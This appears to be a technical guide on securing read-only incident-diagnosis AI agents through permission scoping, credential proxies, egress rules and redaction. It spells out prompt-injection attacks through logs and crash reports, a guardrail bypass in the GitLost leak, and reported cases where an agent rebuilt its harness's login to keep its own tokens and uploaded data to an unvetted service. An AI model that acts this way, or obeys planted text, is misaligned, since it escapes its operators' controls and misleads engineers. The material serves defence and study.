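Filtering the text of commands is easier to set up. The harness might reject any command that contains `DELETE`, or any query that doesn't begin with `SELECT`. This catches simple mistakes but guarantees very little. Such filters can allow a `SELECT` that closes connections and block a search of the logs for the word "delete". Microsoft, describing a year of running its Azure SRE Agent, argues that no policy based on the command alone can separate safe restarts from dangerous ones, because the same restart is routine on a test machine and may be catastrophic on a critical one. Its engineers also found that an action they had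 blocked in one tool was still available through another route that skipped the check.

### Labels and tools that change after approval

The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's author declare that the tool only reads by setting a field called `readOnlyHint`. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, a tool without labels is assumed to be capable of destructive changes, which is a sensible default. But the labels are hints, and a client must not trust them unless it trusts the server that supplies the tool. Vaughan (2026) points out in *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* that a malicious server could label a destructive tool read-only and the specification would not prevent it. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, uses the labels to decide when to ask the user for approval. For security it relies on its own rules and on its sandbox, an isolated environment for running commands.

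Even accurate labels are coarse. `readOnlyHint` records only whether a tool modifies its environment, so an error-rate lookup and a scan of the whole order history can both correctly carry the same label. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) counts five separate proposals for more labels since the first ones appeared in 2025. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026), a post about software that sits between agents and tool servers, lists three suggested fields, one each for private data, sending data out and reversibility, but none for cost or load.

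A label can also become inaccurate after approval. Microsoft found that a tool server could add capabilities without notice after the company had connected it, and that the protocol had no way to detect this. Suppose the web shop approves a server with a tool for searching logs, and two months later the server's developers add an option to mute alerts. The next time the harness loads the list of tools, it gives the model the new option, although nobody at the shop has approved it. Microsoft says it recently closed this gap but does not explain how. In March 2026, MCPProxy's developers still described alerts for changed labels as planned work.

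One remedy is for the harness to save each tool's description, inputs and labels at approval, and to refuse the tool if any of them later differ. This would catch the option to mute alerts, but not a change to the server's code that leaves the description alone. The shop then depends on the credential it gave the server. If that credential only allows log searches, an attempt to mute an alert fails regardless of the tool's label.

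### Six queries from the checkout incident

The table sorts six things an agent might try while checkout is failing. The last column gives a safer way to get all or most of the same information.

| What the agent tries | Group | Safer way |
|---|---|---|
| Get checkout's error rate since 13:50 | Pure read | None needed |
| List checkout's open database connections | Pure read | Query the primary from the agent's own account |
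| Search a year of logs for connection timeouts | Costly read | Search 13:50 to 14:10 first |
| Run `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` on the statement that saves an order | Hidden effect: it saves an order | Run plain `EXPLAIN` |
| Take an order off the warehouse queue to inspect it | Hidden effect: the warehouse can't see the order for a while | Check the queue's length and checkout's logs |
| Read checkout's logs with a credential that holds `nodes/proxy` | Path to execution | Use a credential that can only read container logs |

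The same tool can fall into different groups. The log search is costly because it covers a year; if it covered only 20 minutes, it would be close to a pure read. The agent lists connections with a `SELECT`, and it could close them by adding one function call to the same query. Whoever sorts the operations therefore has to consider the inputs and the target as well as the tool.

Plain `EXPLAIN` can help with resource-intensive reads, because it estimates how much work a query will take before the database runs it. The estimate is in arbitrary units and depends on up-to-date table statistics, but it is usually good enough to distinguish a lookup of one order from a scan of all of them.

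## Giving the agent only the permissions its question needs

PocketOS created a token to manage web domains, and a coding agent used it to delete a database. Permission scoping is meant to prevent this: an administrator limits a credential to the operations a task needs, on the systems it concerns, for as long as the task lasts. The checkout run needs to read five things: the shop's error rates, checkout's logs, its deployment history, its open database connections and its source code. A credential for those reads should not allow the agent to restart checkout or open the payroll records.

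### From a separate identity to an expiring credential

An administrator starts by giving the agent its own identity, an account that no person or other program uses. An agent that runs under an engineer's login has all of that engineer's rights, and nobody can tell from the logs which of them made a call. Azure creates a separate identity for each new agent. Kubernetes has service accounts for this purpose. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a proposed design for securing agents on Kubernetes, gives one to every agent and every kind of tool server. AWS previewed identities for individual agents in December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*.

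The administrator then attaches a role, a list of the operations that the identity may perform. On AWS, `cloudwatch:GetMetricData` permits one operation in one service, while `cloudwatch:*` permits every operation in it, including deleting alarms. AWS advises customers to list individual operations instead of using wildcards.

A role can also limit where those operations apply. AWS gives sample policies that restrict its agent to functions whose names begin with `production-`, to servers tagged as production, or to two named regions. Names and tags are convenient, but engineers can edit them. Tagging a payroll server as production exposes it to the agent, and removing a tag hides a server the agent may need. Some AWS operations don't check tags, so these rules need testing.

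Finally, the credential should expire. On AWS, the agent takes on its role for a time-limited session and receives temporary credentials. Whoever starts the session can attach a session policy, which narrows the role's permissions for that session only. If the checkout run's credential lasts an hour and ends up in a log file, a thief can use it only until that hour is over.

AWS recommends putting broad limits in the role, limits on a particular operation in the session, and limits that depend on who is asking in the user's own token. The database or log store checks that token when the request arrives.

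### A Kubernetes role for the checkout run

Kubernetes divides a cluster into namespaces, named partitions that usually belong to one team or application. This role lets an agent inspect the programs in the shop's namespace:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: checkout-diagnosis
  namespace: shop-production
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "pods/log", "events"]
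  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments", "replicasets"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
```

The verb `get` fetches one object, `list` fetches all objects of a kind, and `watch` streams changes as they happen. A pod is one running copy of a program, in one or more containers. Deployments and replica sets show which version is running and which ran before it. Kubernetes refuses anything that no role allows, so the administrator doesn't have to list forbidden operations.

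Podala Narasimha makes these three verbs the default and excludes four kinds of resource, because each offers a direct path to more power:

- `pods/exec` runs commands inside a container. From inside checkout's container, the agent could use checkout's own database password and change orders.
- `secrets` holds passwords and keys. Reading one changes nothing in the cluster, but the agent can then act as whoever owns the key. `list` returns the contents too, so removing only `get` would not help.
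- `serviceaccounts/token` issues credentials for other service accounts. An agent that could create one for the deployment system would have the deployment system's rights.
- The objects that define roles would let an agent with write access to them enlarge its own role.

A role limited to a namespace also can't grant `nodes/proxy`, the permission that let monitoring tools run commands, because nodes don't belong to any namespace. Such a role can still expose passwords, because developers sometimes write them directly into a deployment's settings, where anyone who can `get` the deployment can read them.

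The agent doesn't need to hold the credential for this role. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent's pod has no network route to the Kubernetes API. The agent sends requests to a gateway, which passes approved ones to a tool server that holds the token. An attacker who took over the agent could misuse its tools but would find no Kubernetes token to steal. Podala Narasimha argues for the design by reasoning through possible attacks and reports no measurements of how well it stops them.

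### Computing the effective permission

An agent's role is only one of the limits on it. The *effective permission* is what the agent can really do once every limit that applies to it has been taken together. If all the limits have to agree, the effective permission is their intersection:

$$P_{\text{effective}} = P_{\text{role}} \cap P_{\text{user}} \cap P_{\text{session}} \cap P_{\text{platform}}$$

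$P_{\text{role}}$ is what the agent's role allows and $P_{\text{user}}$ is what the person asking could do herself. $P_{\text{session}}$ is what the session policy allows for this run. $P_{\text{platform}}$ is the limit that the agent's supplier enforces, whatever role the customer attaches.

Let $D$ be the five diagnostic reads in the checkout incident. The agent's role allows only reads, but because other teams share the agent, the role also covers customers' orders and the catalogue's logs. A careless wildcard also lets the role read the key for the payment company. The engineer on call can restart checkout and read that key, but she isn't cleared to see orders. The session policy covers both reads and writes for the shop's error rates and everything that belongs to checkout. The platform blocks any command that fetches stored keys.

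$$
\begin{aligned}
P_{\text{role}} &= D \cup \{\text{orders},\ \text{catalogue logs},\ \text{payment key}\}\\
P_{\text{user}} &= D \cup \{\text{catalogue logs},\ \text{payment key},\ \text{restart}\}\\
P_{\text{session}} &= D \cup \{\text{orders},\ \text{payment key},\ \text{restart}\}\\
P_{\text{platform}} &= D \cup \{\text{orders},\ \text{catalogue logs},\ \text{restart}\}
\end{aligned}
$$

Only the five reads appear in all four sets, so $P_{\text{effective}} = D$. Every set is too generous by three permissions, yet the agent ends up with exactly what it needs. Dropping any one of them lets something through:

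| Limit dropped | What the agent gains | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Restarting checkout | The errors stop for a few minutes and the idle connections, the best evidence, are gone |
| User | Reading customers' orders | The engineer sees names and addresses she isn't cleared to see |
| Session | Reading the catalogue's logs | The run takes in text that has nothing to do with the fault |
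| Platform | Reading the payment key | The key enters the model's text, and perhaps the report |

Takayama, who tested AWS's feature for making changes, explains that an operation goes ahead only if both the role and the session policy allow it. AWS also sets its own limit on permissions, so Takayama's agent couldn't write to storage even with an administrator policy attached. Customers can add another limit, called a permissions boundary, which still restricts the role if someone later edits its policies, according to AWS's *Understanding permissions*.

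The formula applies to one system at a time. An AWS role has no effect on what the agent can do in GitHub, where a separate token sets the limits, so someone has to compute the set again for every connected tool. The formula also has exceptions within AWS. A storage bucket or queue can have its own policy granting access, and a permissions boundary doesn't limit access granted that way, as the security vendor Native notes.

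An intersection of permissions can also be too small, and the reason is hard to find because each set looks right when checked alone. In *AWS DevOps Agent*, a thread on AWS's support forum from when the product was in preview, a customer reported that the agent found no resources. AWS's policy simulator confirmed that the role allowed the search, and the same search worked when the customer assumed the role manually. The agent's error message read "no session policy allows the resource-explorer-2:Search action". AWS's service had attached a session policy without that permission, so the customer could not have fixed the problem by adding permissions to the role. An AWS support engineer later replied that the company had improved this part of the product for new setups.

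### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less. Suppose a junior developer on the catalogue team can't read customers' orders but can chat with the shop's agent. He asks why an order failed. The agent looks it up using its own role and replies with the error and the customer's name and address. The database correctly allows the query because the agent's role may read orders, so the developer gets the customer's data without breaking into anything.

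The same thing can happen through a shared agent's memory. Microsoft warns that a user can teach an agent behaviour that later affects a session with more permissions. Classmethod, which published Takayama's tests, found that everyone who uses the same installation of AWS's agent shares its memories, skills and custom agents. A note from the junior developer such as "for payment errors, include the full order" would therefore also apply when a database administrator asks a question.

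The remedy is delegated identity, in which each request carries the authority of the person who asked as well as the agent's. Podala Narasimha describes how this works with OAuth Token Exchange, a standard for swapping one access token for another:

1. The developer logs in, and his token reaches the gateway along with his question.
2. The gateway swaps it for a narrower token that names him as the user and the agent as the party acting for him.
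3. The tool server checks what each of them may do and allows only what both may.

The order lookup now fails because the developer doesn't have permission to do it himself. If an alert starts the run, there is no user, so the alert needs a service identity whose permissions are used in place of a user's.

Kubernetes offers a second method, impersonation, but it doesn't produce an intersection by itself. The agent sends a request under the engineer's name and Kubernetes checks her permissions, while the audit log records both identities. If she can delete deployments, the agent can too when it impersonates her. Podala Narasimha limits which people the agent may impersonate and adds a policy that stops agents from deleting workloads. However, the sample policy as written applies only to requests made under an agent's service account, so it would not block a deletion requested under the engineer's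 name.

Under Microsoft's rule for shared agents, the caller's authority may be narrowed by the environment but "must never be widened by the agent". Its documentation for Azure SRE Agent describes something looser. According to *Agent Permissions*, the agent first checks whether its own identity has the necessary rights and, if so, uses them. *User Roles and Permissions* says that anyone with the Standard User role can chat and run diagnostics, but not approve changes. So a Standard User can apparently ask about a system she has no right to open in Azure. The rule and the documentation agree only if "authority" means her role within the agent, not her rights in Azure.

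A newer version of the product avoids the problem. Microsoft's *azure sre agent* announcements from November 2026 describe a preview in which a developer opens a debugging session from an application's page. The session uses the developer's own Azure identity, has read-only access, and asks before it reads anything. The Azure credentials stay in the developer's browser, so this design doesn't suit overnight alerts, when no developer has a session open.

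AWS could also become the confused deputy, because one AWS service runs agents for many customers and each customer's role has to trust it. Without further conditions, another customer might get that service to use the shop's role. To prevent this, when a customer activates the agent through AWS Support, AWS sets the role to accept requests only for agents in that customer's account.

### An agent that obtained its own credential

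Short-lived credentials failed in an early test at Microsoft. Azure SRE Agent was trying out a feature for proposing code changes on GitHub when its GitHub token expired. The harness was supposed to supply a new one, but the agent instead read the harness's source code and worked out how it logged in. The login used a device-code flow, in which a program shows a code and a person approves it on a web page. The agent rebuilt this flow, asked a researcher to complete the login, and saved the resulting tokens to its own disk for reuse.

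One of them was a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens when old ones expire. The agent could therefore keep its access past the expiry date, using a credential that the harness had not issued and did not control. Nobody had attacked the agent, and Microsoft counts this among several incidents in which the agent behaved normally in an environment that allowed the wrong outcome. The researcher's approval did not protect against this either, because a login request from a tool under test looks much like any other.

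The harness and the code the model wrote ran on the same machine, so the agent could read the controls meant to limit it. Microsoft considered adding checks inside the harness, but an agent that can read a check can also modify it, disable it or find a way around it. Instead, Microsoft now runs the model's code in a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel and keeps the harness, its policies and its credentials outside.

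This created a new difficulty, because tools inside the virtual machine still have to log in to GitHub and Azure. A list of permitted destinations would not make it safe to keep credentials there. The agent has to be able to reach GitHub, and a thief could also use a stolen GitHub token on GitHub. Microsoft therefore lets the sandbox use credentials without holding them. In the checkout run, comparing the two versions of the source code would work like this:

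1. The version-control tool `git` asks for a credential as usual. It receives a handle, a string that is worthless anywhere else.
2. `git` sends its request with the handle attached. The request has to pass through a proxy outside the virtual machine.
3. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to the tool call now in progress, that the request is going to checkout's repository, that the operation is the approved one, and that nobody has used the handle before.
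4. If all four checks pass, the proxy replaces the handle with a real, short-lived credential and forwards the request.
5. The source code comes back, and the handle stops working.

Each check blocks a different misuse. A program left running from an earlier call can't use the handle, because the handle is tied to the current call. A handle for checkout's repository can't open another repository, even on the same site. A handle that permits reading can't push new code, and a copy in a log file is useless once the request has gone through. The agent can no longer repeat what it did with GitHub, because the proxy manages expiry and renewal where the model's code can't reach them.

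The design is persuasive, though Microsoft gives no figures on how often the proxy has refused a request or how much delay it adds. The proxy also becomes a valuable target for attackers because it can obtain the real credentials for every connected system. Handles don't prevent a tool from returning a password as ordinary data, for example when it reads a configuration file.

### AWS Agent Spaces and Azure scopes

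AWS limits an agent through an *Agent Space*, a container with its own permissions, AWS accounts and connections to outside tools. The agent has a separate role in each account. AWS recommends one space for each on-call team, and separate spaces for production and testing. In its example of an online shop, the production space has three accounts, for the front end, the API and the databases, and a second space holds the staging and development accounts.

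The separation is less complete for outside tools. According to AWS, a customer registers GitHub or Slack once for a whole AWS account, then chooses which repositories or channels each space may use. The spaces therefore share one login, and those choices determine how their access differs.

Azure ties permissions to the agent's identity. The agent can do nothing until the customer assigns it resource groups (Azure's folders for related resources). The lower of the two permission levels, Reader, then lets it view resources, logs and metrics in those groups. The customer can widen this access to a subscription, which contains many groups, or narrow it to a single resource. For agents that make changes, Microsoft recommends starting with a single resource and using a whole subscription only for development and testing. For reading, it accepts a whole subscription as convenient.

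Even at the Reader level, Azure always gives the agent the Monitoring Contributor role across the entire subscription so that it can acknowledge and close alerts. The role also lets it update monitoring settings. An agent that wrongly closed the 14:05 alert could delay the repair without changing checkout itself, so a customer who wants a strictly read-only agent has to check which permissions the level includes.

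| | AWS | Azure |
|---|---|---|
| What bounds the agent | An Agent Space with chosen accounts and tools | An identity with chosen resource groups |
| Ways to narrow it | Service, operation, name, tag, region | Resource, resource group, subscription, custom role |
| Blocked even with a broad role | Operations outside AWS's own list | Delete commands and all commands for Key Vault, Azure's store of keys and passwords |
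| If a permission is missing | The call fails | The call fails, and the agent can ask to borrow an administrator's rights |

The last row matters most for the intersection formula. When Azure SRE Agent lacks a permission, an administrator can click "Grant permissions" and the agent repeats the command with the administrator's rights. With that approval, the agent has the union of both sets of permissions, whereas delegated identity would have used the administrator's permissions as a further limit. The agent can also use the administrator's rights for more than one command. In what Microsoft calls deep investigations, it reuses the administrator's token for every operation until the task ends. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, another version of the same documentation, instead describes the agent returning to its own identity after the one operation. It is safer for administrators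 to assume that the agent will use their token until the task ends.

### When a narrow scope hides the cause

Engineers usually discover a missing permission during an incident, when they have little time to fix it. The gap can also lead the agent to a wrong conclusion, which can be worse than an unfinished investigation. Suppose the colleague's firewall edit at 14:04 had caused the checkout failure, and the network team kept its firewall rules in a separate account. An agent without access to that account would see timeouts, a recent deployment and no sign of a firewall change. It would probably conclude that the deployment caused the failure. AWS warns that an agent with too narrow a scope may miss causes in the infrastructure that an application depends on.

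Permissions can also go out of date even when nobody has changed them. When AWS made its agent generally available, it replaced the preview policies and told existing customers to remove the old ones and attach new ones in every connected account. Some teams find after setup that investigations fail because a company-wide policy blocks the agent's calls. In June 2026, Takayama couldn't get AWS's agent to query stored account activity because AWS's own limit on the agent's permissions blocked it from looking up the table. AWS lifted that block in early July. Podala Narasimha expects the same trouble with Kubernetes, where a layered design produces many policies that someone has to keep consistent.

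These reasons justify drawing the scope more carefully, but not giving the agent an administrator's role. A diagnostic agent needs broad access to fairly harmless facts, such as error rates, deployment times and firewall rules, but it rarely needs the contents of orders or stored keys. For investigations that cross team boundaries, AWS suggests that each application's space include read-only access to the shared accounts the application depends on. That access would have been enough to find the edit in the firewall example.

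The harness can show the remaining gaps in the agent's access by listing every refused call in the report. An engineer who reads "access denied: firewall rules" knows that the agent has not ruled out the firewall. AWS also recommends looking for gaps before an incident happens, by starting a test investigation with a symptom such as slow responses from checkout and noting which accounts the agent couldn't reach. The upkeep can be manageable even at scale. AWS describes a platform team of a few engineers that maintains more than 1,000 Agent Spaces from shared templates, although AWS sells the product.

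Permissions are much easier to add than to remove, because people complain when a missing permission blocks an investigation, but an unnecessary one goes unnoticed until someone misuses it. AWS updated its ready-made policy twice between late June and early July 2026, and Takayama found only additions in both updates. The list of permissions that customers can choose to add also grew, from five services on 25 June to eight on 31 July. It now includes reading individual records from DynamoDB, an AWS database where a shop might well keep its orders.

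It makes more sense to sort a diagnostic agent's unused permissions by what they expose than to follow the usual practice of removing any that nobody has used for some months. The shop may go a year without a firewall fault and then need the agent to read the firewall rules within minutes. Permission to read those rules can stay in the role, and an engineer can grant access to order records for an hour when an investigation calls for it.

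## Planted instructions and leaks through a read-only agent

Suppose the web shop gives its agent only the five reads that the checkout investigation needs. The agent can't change production, but it reads text that strangers wrote and writes a report that engineers act on, so a stranger can try to plant a false diagnosis in the report. The agent can also pass private data to people or systems that shouldn't have it, even without an attack.

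### How strangers write in a company's logs

A company's own software produces its telemetry but copies in values that visitors supply. A web server's log typically records the address a visitor requested and the User-Agent, a line identifying the visitor's browser. After a failed login, many programs log the attempted username. A visitor can replace any of these values with a sentence. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) points out that cloud logs have the same weakness with the names of stored files. Whoever uploads a file chooses its name, and the provider records that name word for word.

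Failed requests are especially useful to an attacker. Engineers want to see the input that caused a failure, so they have their programs log it.

Some monitoring services accept entire error reports from outside. Sentry, for example, accepts application crash reports from anyone who has a project's DSN, a key that is often public. In June 2026, Tenet Security showed that a fake report could make coding agents run an attacker's code. According to The Hacker News (2026), Sentry's MCP server passes such reports to agents as trusted system output. Tenet explained in a post quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that an agent cannot verify that a real crash produced the report. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, the agents ran the code even when told to ignore it. A read-only agent would still have read the fake report, though it could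 not have run the code.

### From a customer's request to a false diagnosis

In the checkout incident, prompt injection through a log could work like this:

1. At 14:06, an attacker notices that checkout is failing. She requests a basket that doesn't exist. Where the basket number should be, she writes a sentence phrased like an engineer's note. It blames the timeouts on the shop's payment library and recommends an older release, which has a known security flaw.
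2. Checkout can't find the basket, so it logs an error that includes the value it received.
3. At 14:10, the agent searches checkout's logs for errors. The harness returns hundreds of genuine timeouts along with the attacker's sentence, all as text.
4. The sentence offers a cause and a remedy that fit the symptoms. The agent looks up which version of the library is installed, adds it to its notes, and stops before listing the open database connections.
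5. The agent reports that the payment library is at fault. The engineer installs the older release.

Installing the library restarts checkout, which frees the 50 stuck connections. The errors stop for a few minutes, so the diagnosis looks correct, but the shop now runs software that the attacker knows how to break into. The agent never exceeded its permissions, and the engineer was allowed to make the change, but she made it because of a sentence the attacker had written.

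### Experiments with planted telemetry

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested this kind of attack on agents that investigate incidents. (AIOps is short for AI for IT operations.) They used three demonstration applications (a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site), two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful remedies. The remedies were adding a software source that the attacker controlled, downgrading a service to a vulnerable version and weakening a security setting. Pasquini and colleagues ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials.

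Their attack tool used no information about the target's internals. It explored the application's public pages, then sent faulty requests containing the planted text. In one example on the social network, 120 requests produced 29 telemetry entries containing the text. The errors also set off an alert, which started the agent.

The attack succeeded in about 90% of trials, where success meant that the agent's remedy matched the planted one. Another language model judged whether they matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand. These agents were not read-only, since they could run shell commands. But a recommendation was enough to count as a success, and a read-only agent can recommend a downgrade just as easily. The study doesn't show how often an engineer would follow the recommendation.

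Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten standard injections, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, on the combination that was easiest to attack. None worked, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in more than half of the trials. The successful texts instead supplied a plausible cause and a fix, which the agent adopted because its task was to find them.

In one run, the agent added the web server's exact version to the false diagnosis, although the attacker's text had not included it. This makes an engineer's review harder, because she can check the version and find it correct.

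The hotel site was the hardest target, at 82%. An attacker could insert text only into the web addresses recorded in the site's traces, and the encoding of spaces and punctuation garbled that text.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) reports a similar experiment on security logs. Pandey and Bhujang generated artificial records of attacks, such as attempts to insert database commands into a web request, and added planted text to them. They then asked gpt-4o-mini, an older small model, to label each record, summarise it or recommend a response. They tested every combination of four kinds of planted text, four levels of defence and the three tasks, which gave 48 conditions with 120 attack records in each.

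Plain orders to disregard earlier instructions never changed a label, but false claims to be an administrator led the model to label 68% of the attacks harmless when there was no defence. Text that imitated the end of the log and added a verdict was the most effective against summaries, corrupting 96% of them. In these summaries, the model almost always left the attack out or played it down instead of calling it harmless outright, so a filter that looked only for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them.

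The table gives the success rate of whichever planted text worked best in each case. The last column shows the average over all the texts and tasks.

| Defence | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% | 26.6% |
| Fields marked as untrusted data | 17% | 75% | 37% | 17.3% |
| Marked fields, suspicious phrases removed | 22% | 35% | 21% | 13.2% |
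| Marked fields, answers limited to fixed forms | 33% | 38% | 20% | 11.8% |

The averages make the defences look better than they are, because they include two of the four kinds of text that hardly ever worked, and an attacker would choose one that works. Summaries are also the task closest to a diagnostic agent's report. However, the model had no tools, so it could not check a suspicious record against anything else.

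### What newer models and detectors achieve

Better models resist the attack somewhat more. In the experiment by Pasquini and colleagues, it succeeded in 96% of trials with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1, which more often identified a planted line as out of place. Even the most resistant combination of model and agent design, started on a schedule without an alert, adopted the planted remedy in 11 of 15 runs.

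Neither experiment covers the models that companies were using by late 2026, and results in this field go out of date quickly. A simulator that Pandey and Bhujang built from earlier research predicted that plain orders would succeed 92% of the time, but the actual rate was zero. Assuming that the 90% figure still holds would be just as risky. The attack on Sentry users shows that planted telemetry could still steer coding agents in mid-2026, but it doesn't provide a success rate for diagnostic agents.

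Detectors that scan text for injections have done badly on logs. Pasquini and colleagues applied three of them to every line their agents read. Products from Microsoft and Meta missed every planted text, and the research system DataSentinel caught 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm, which suggests they were looking for the standard orders that fail anyway. *LogJack* (2026), which tested eight models from seven providers on planted cloud logs, also tested guardrails from AWS, Google and Microsoft and an open-source classifier. Log formatting made all of them fail when they scanned the model's input. AWS lists classifiers of this general kind among its agent's safeguards, so customers shouldn't rely on them much.

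Systems that track where each piece of text came from have done better. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes one, RTBAS, that prevented every targeted attack in AgentDojo, a test suite for agents that use tools, with little loss of usefulness. It is unclear how well this works in incidents. Pasquini and colleagues argue that defences built on expected behaviour are hard to apply to diagnosis, because nobody knows in advance which steps an investigation will need.

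### Three conditions for serious harm

A useful rule holds that serious harm from an injection typically needs three things together in one session:

- the agent reads untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive data or powerful actions;
- it can send information out or change something.

According to Podala Narasimha, the programmer Simon Willison popularised the idea and Meta turned it into a design rule, the "Agents Rule of Two". In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison called the combination the "lethal trifecta" when describing an earlier attack, in which an issue (a bug report) planted in a public repository led an agent to reveal private information.

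The rule is attractive because a builder can limit the damage by removing any one condition, without solving prompt injection. For a diagnostic agent, untrusted input is the hardest condition to remove, since the logs of a public website always contain some.

#### GitLost

GitLost, which the security firm Noma disclosed in early July 2026, fits the rule. It exploited GitHub Agentic Workflows, which run an agent when something happens in a code repository. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the workflow Noma attacked. The agent started when an issue was assigned, read the issue's title and text, and replied with a public comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

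The attacker only had to open an issue in the public repository and wait. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) adds that the attacker didn't need to be authenticated. The issue contained a request for a file in a private repository, and the agent posted the file's contents in a public reply. GitHub's guardrails were supposed to prevent this, but Noma got past them by starting the request with the word "Additionally".

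*Under the hood* (2026) explains that GitHub had designed the product with explicit limits on permissions, outputs and network access. The leak stayed within this workflow's limits, which allowed the agent to read the private repositories and post comments. So the agent was read-only in the sense that matters to most companies, with one channel for delivering its findings. A diagnostic agent that posts reports to a chat channel has the same kind of access.

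Noma considers the flaw impossible to fix in code, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. That is plausible for the model's tendency to follow instructions, but a customer can prevent the leak through configuration. Aident AI's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, a vendor's guide, points out that the agent's GitHub tools can reach every repository its credential covers unless someone sets a limit. Restricting them to the current repository would have left the agent with no private file to reveal. GitHub also offers a filter that keeps the agent from seeing text written by people without standing in the project, though a workflow that sorts bug reports from the public can't use it.

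#### Two leaks without an attacker

Azure SRE Agent once received a screenshot in an alert and had no tool for interpreting images. It found a free text-recognition service on the internet, uploaded the screenshot and read the returned text. Microsoft had used a test image, so the upload exposed no customer data, but a real screenshot could have put customer data on a server that nobody at Microsoft had vetted. The agent's prompt prohibited this, but the network allowed the upload.

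In another investigation, the agent found a credential that a customer had left in a source code repository. It repeated the credential in its report and saved a copy to memory with a reminder not to use it. The reminder didn't undo the leak, because the secret was now in two more places where someone replacing a leaked password would probably not think to look.

| Case | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Way out |
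|---|---|---|---|
| GitLost | A stranger's issue | Private repositories | A public comment |
| Uploaded screenshot | None needed | Possibly customer data | The open internet |
| Saved secret | None needed | A customer's credential | The report and the agent's memory |
| False checkout diagnosis | A request with planted text | None needed by the agent | A report to an engineer who can change production |

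The rule works well against theft by an outsider, but three of the four cases caused harm, or could have, even though a condition was missing. Neither of Microsoft's cases involved planted text. In the checkout example, the engineer supplies the powerful access, so checking only the agent's permissions would miss the danger. Removing one condition limits what an attacker can steal through the agent, but it doesn't prevent honest mistakes or misleading reports.

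Memory can also bring the conditions together across separate runs. Shah and Kathrotia describe a web agent that read one manipulated product page, saved the planted instructions and recalled them later on other websites. A shop's agent might likewise save a planted "lesson" in a run without access to private data, then apply it in a run with that access. When a memory system merges its notes, it can also lose the record of how far to trust them. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model in one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite. Storing an authority label with each note eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

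### Denying outgoing traffic by default

Microsoft responded to the screenshot upload by blocking all outgoing traffic from the agent's virtual machine except what its operators permit. The agent can still try to upload an image, but the request doesn't leave the virtual machine.

Podala Narasimha proposes much the same egress control for Kubernetes. The agent may reach the cluster's name service, the gateway to its tools and a short list of outside hosts, usually just the model's. The list has to use host names because outside services change their IP addresses. Kubernetes' standard network policy can't match names, so the cluster needs an add-on such as Cilium. Code that the model writes normally gets no outside access. If a task needs the internet, a person has to approve, and the traffic goes through a proxy that inspects it.

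This would have stopped the screenshot upload but not GitLost, because the private file left through GitHub, which the agent had to reach. Microsoft's single-use credential handles limit what an agent can do at each destination, but an approved comment can still contain the wrong text.

The agent's reports can also leak data. AWS's agent can post updates to Slack and open tickets and support cases, and customers are likely to permit all of these. If a chat program loads images automatically, an attacker can get the agent to include an image whose address contains private data. The reader's computer then sends that data to the attacker's server, and the agent's network rules don't cover that request. A harness can prevent this by delivering reports as plain text to a fixed, private channel and by screening what the agent proposes to send.

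Even a DNS lookup can carry a little data inside the requested name, so the DNS server should refuse names that aren't on the allowlist. Egress rules can't stop a false diagnosis, because the harmful text is sent to its intended destination.

### Redacting text before the model reads it

Redaction replaces sensitive values with placeholders. A company can do it when a program writes a log, or the harness can do it when a tool returns a result. It has to happen before the text reaches the model. In the case of the saved secret, the value had already spread to memory, investigation notes and other agents by the time anyone could have cleaned up the report.

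Microsoft is testing a filter between the tools and the model, so far only internally. Such a filter catches only the secrets it recognises. Many access keys are easy to find because they have a fixed prefix and length. Passwords that people choose are harder because they may look like any other word, and customers' names and addresses are harder still.

AWS states that its agent "does not filter PII information" when it summarises data from investigations or writes chat responses. PII is personally identifiable information, such as names and email addresses. AWS advises customers to redact PII before storing data in logs. Redaction protects the data from everyone who reads the logs, including the agent, but doesn't protect data in logs that the shop stored earlier. It also removes details that an engineer might need. For example, if checkout fails only for customers with an apostrophe in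 their surname, an engineer can't see that pattern in logs without surnames.

So an AWS customer whose logs contain email addresses should expect them to appear in reports. For the checkout incident, the easier remedy is to have the agent request less data. The error message, the time and the number of open connections are enough to find the fault, so the log tool can leave out the customer fields.

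### Separating what the shop wrote from what the customer wrote

Checkout's error line contains text that the shop's software wrote, such as the time and the error code, and text that the visitor typed. If the harness can distinguish the two, it can withhold the visitor's text.

Pasquini and colleagues built a defence called AIOpsShield on this idea. Before the agent goes into service, the tool sends the application many requests containing a unique marker and then searches all the telemetry for it. An outsider can write to any place where the marker appears. For each kind of entry, a language model then drafts a pattern that separates the outsider's value from the rest. The three demonstration applications needed 12, 84 and 132 patterns.

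During a run, the tool replaces each outside value with a label such as `User#12`. The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that forty errors came from one user without reading what that user typed. Human engineers keep access to the original logs.

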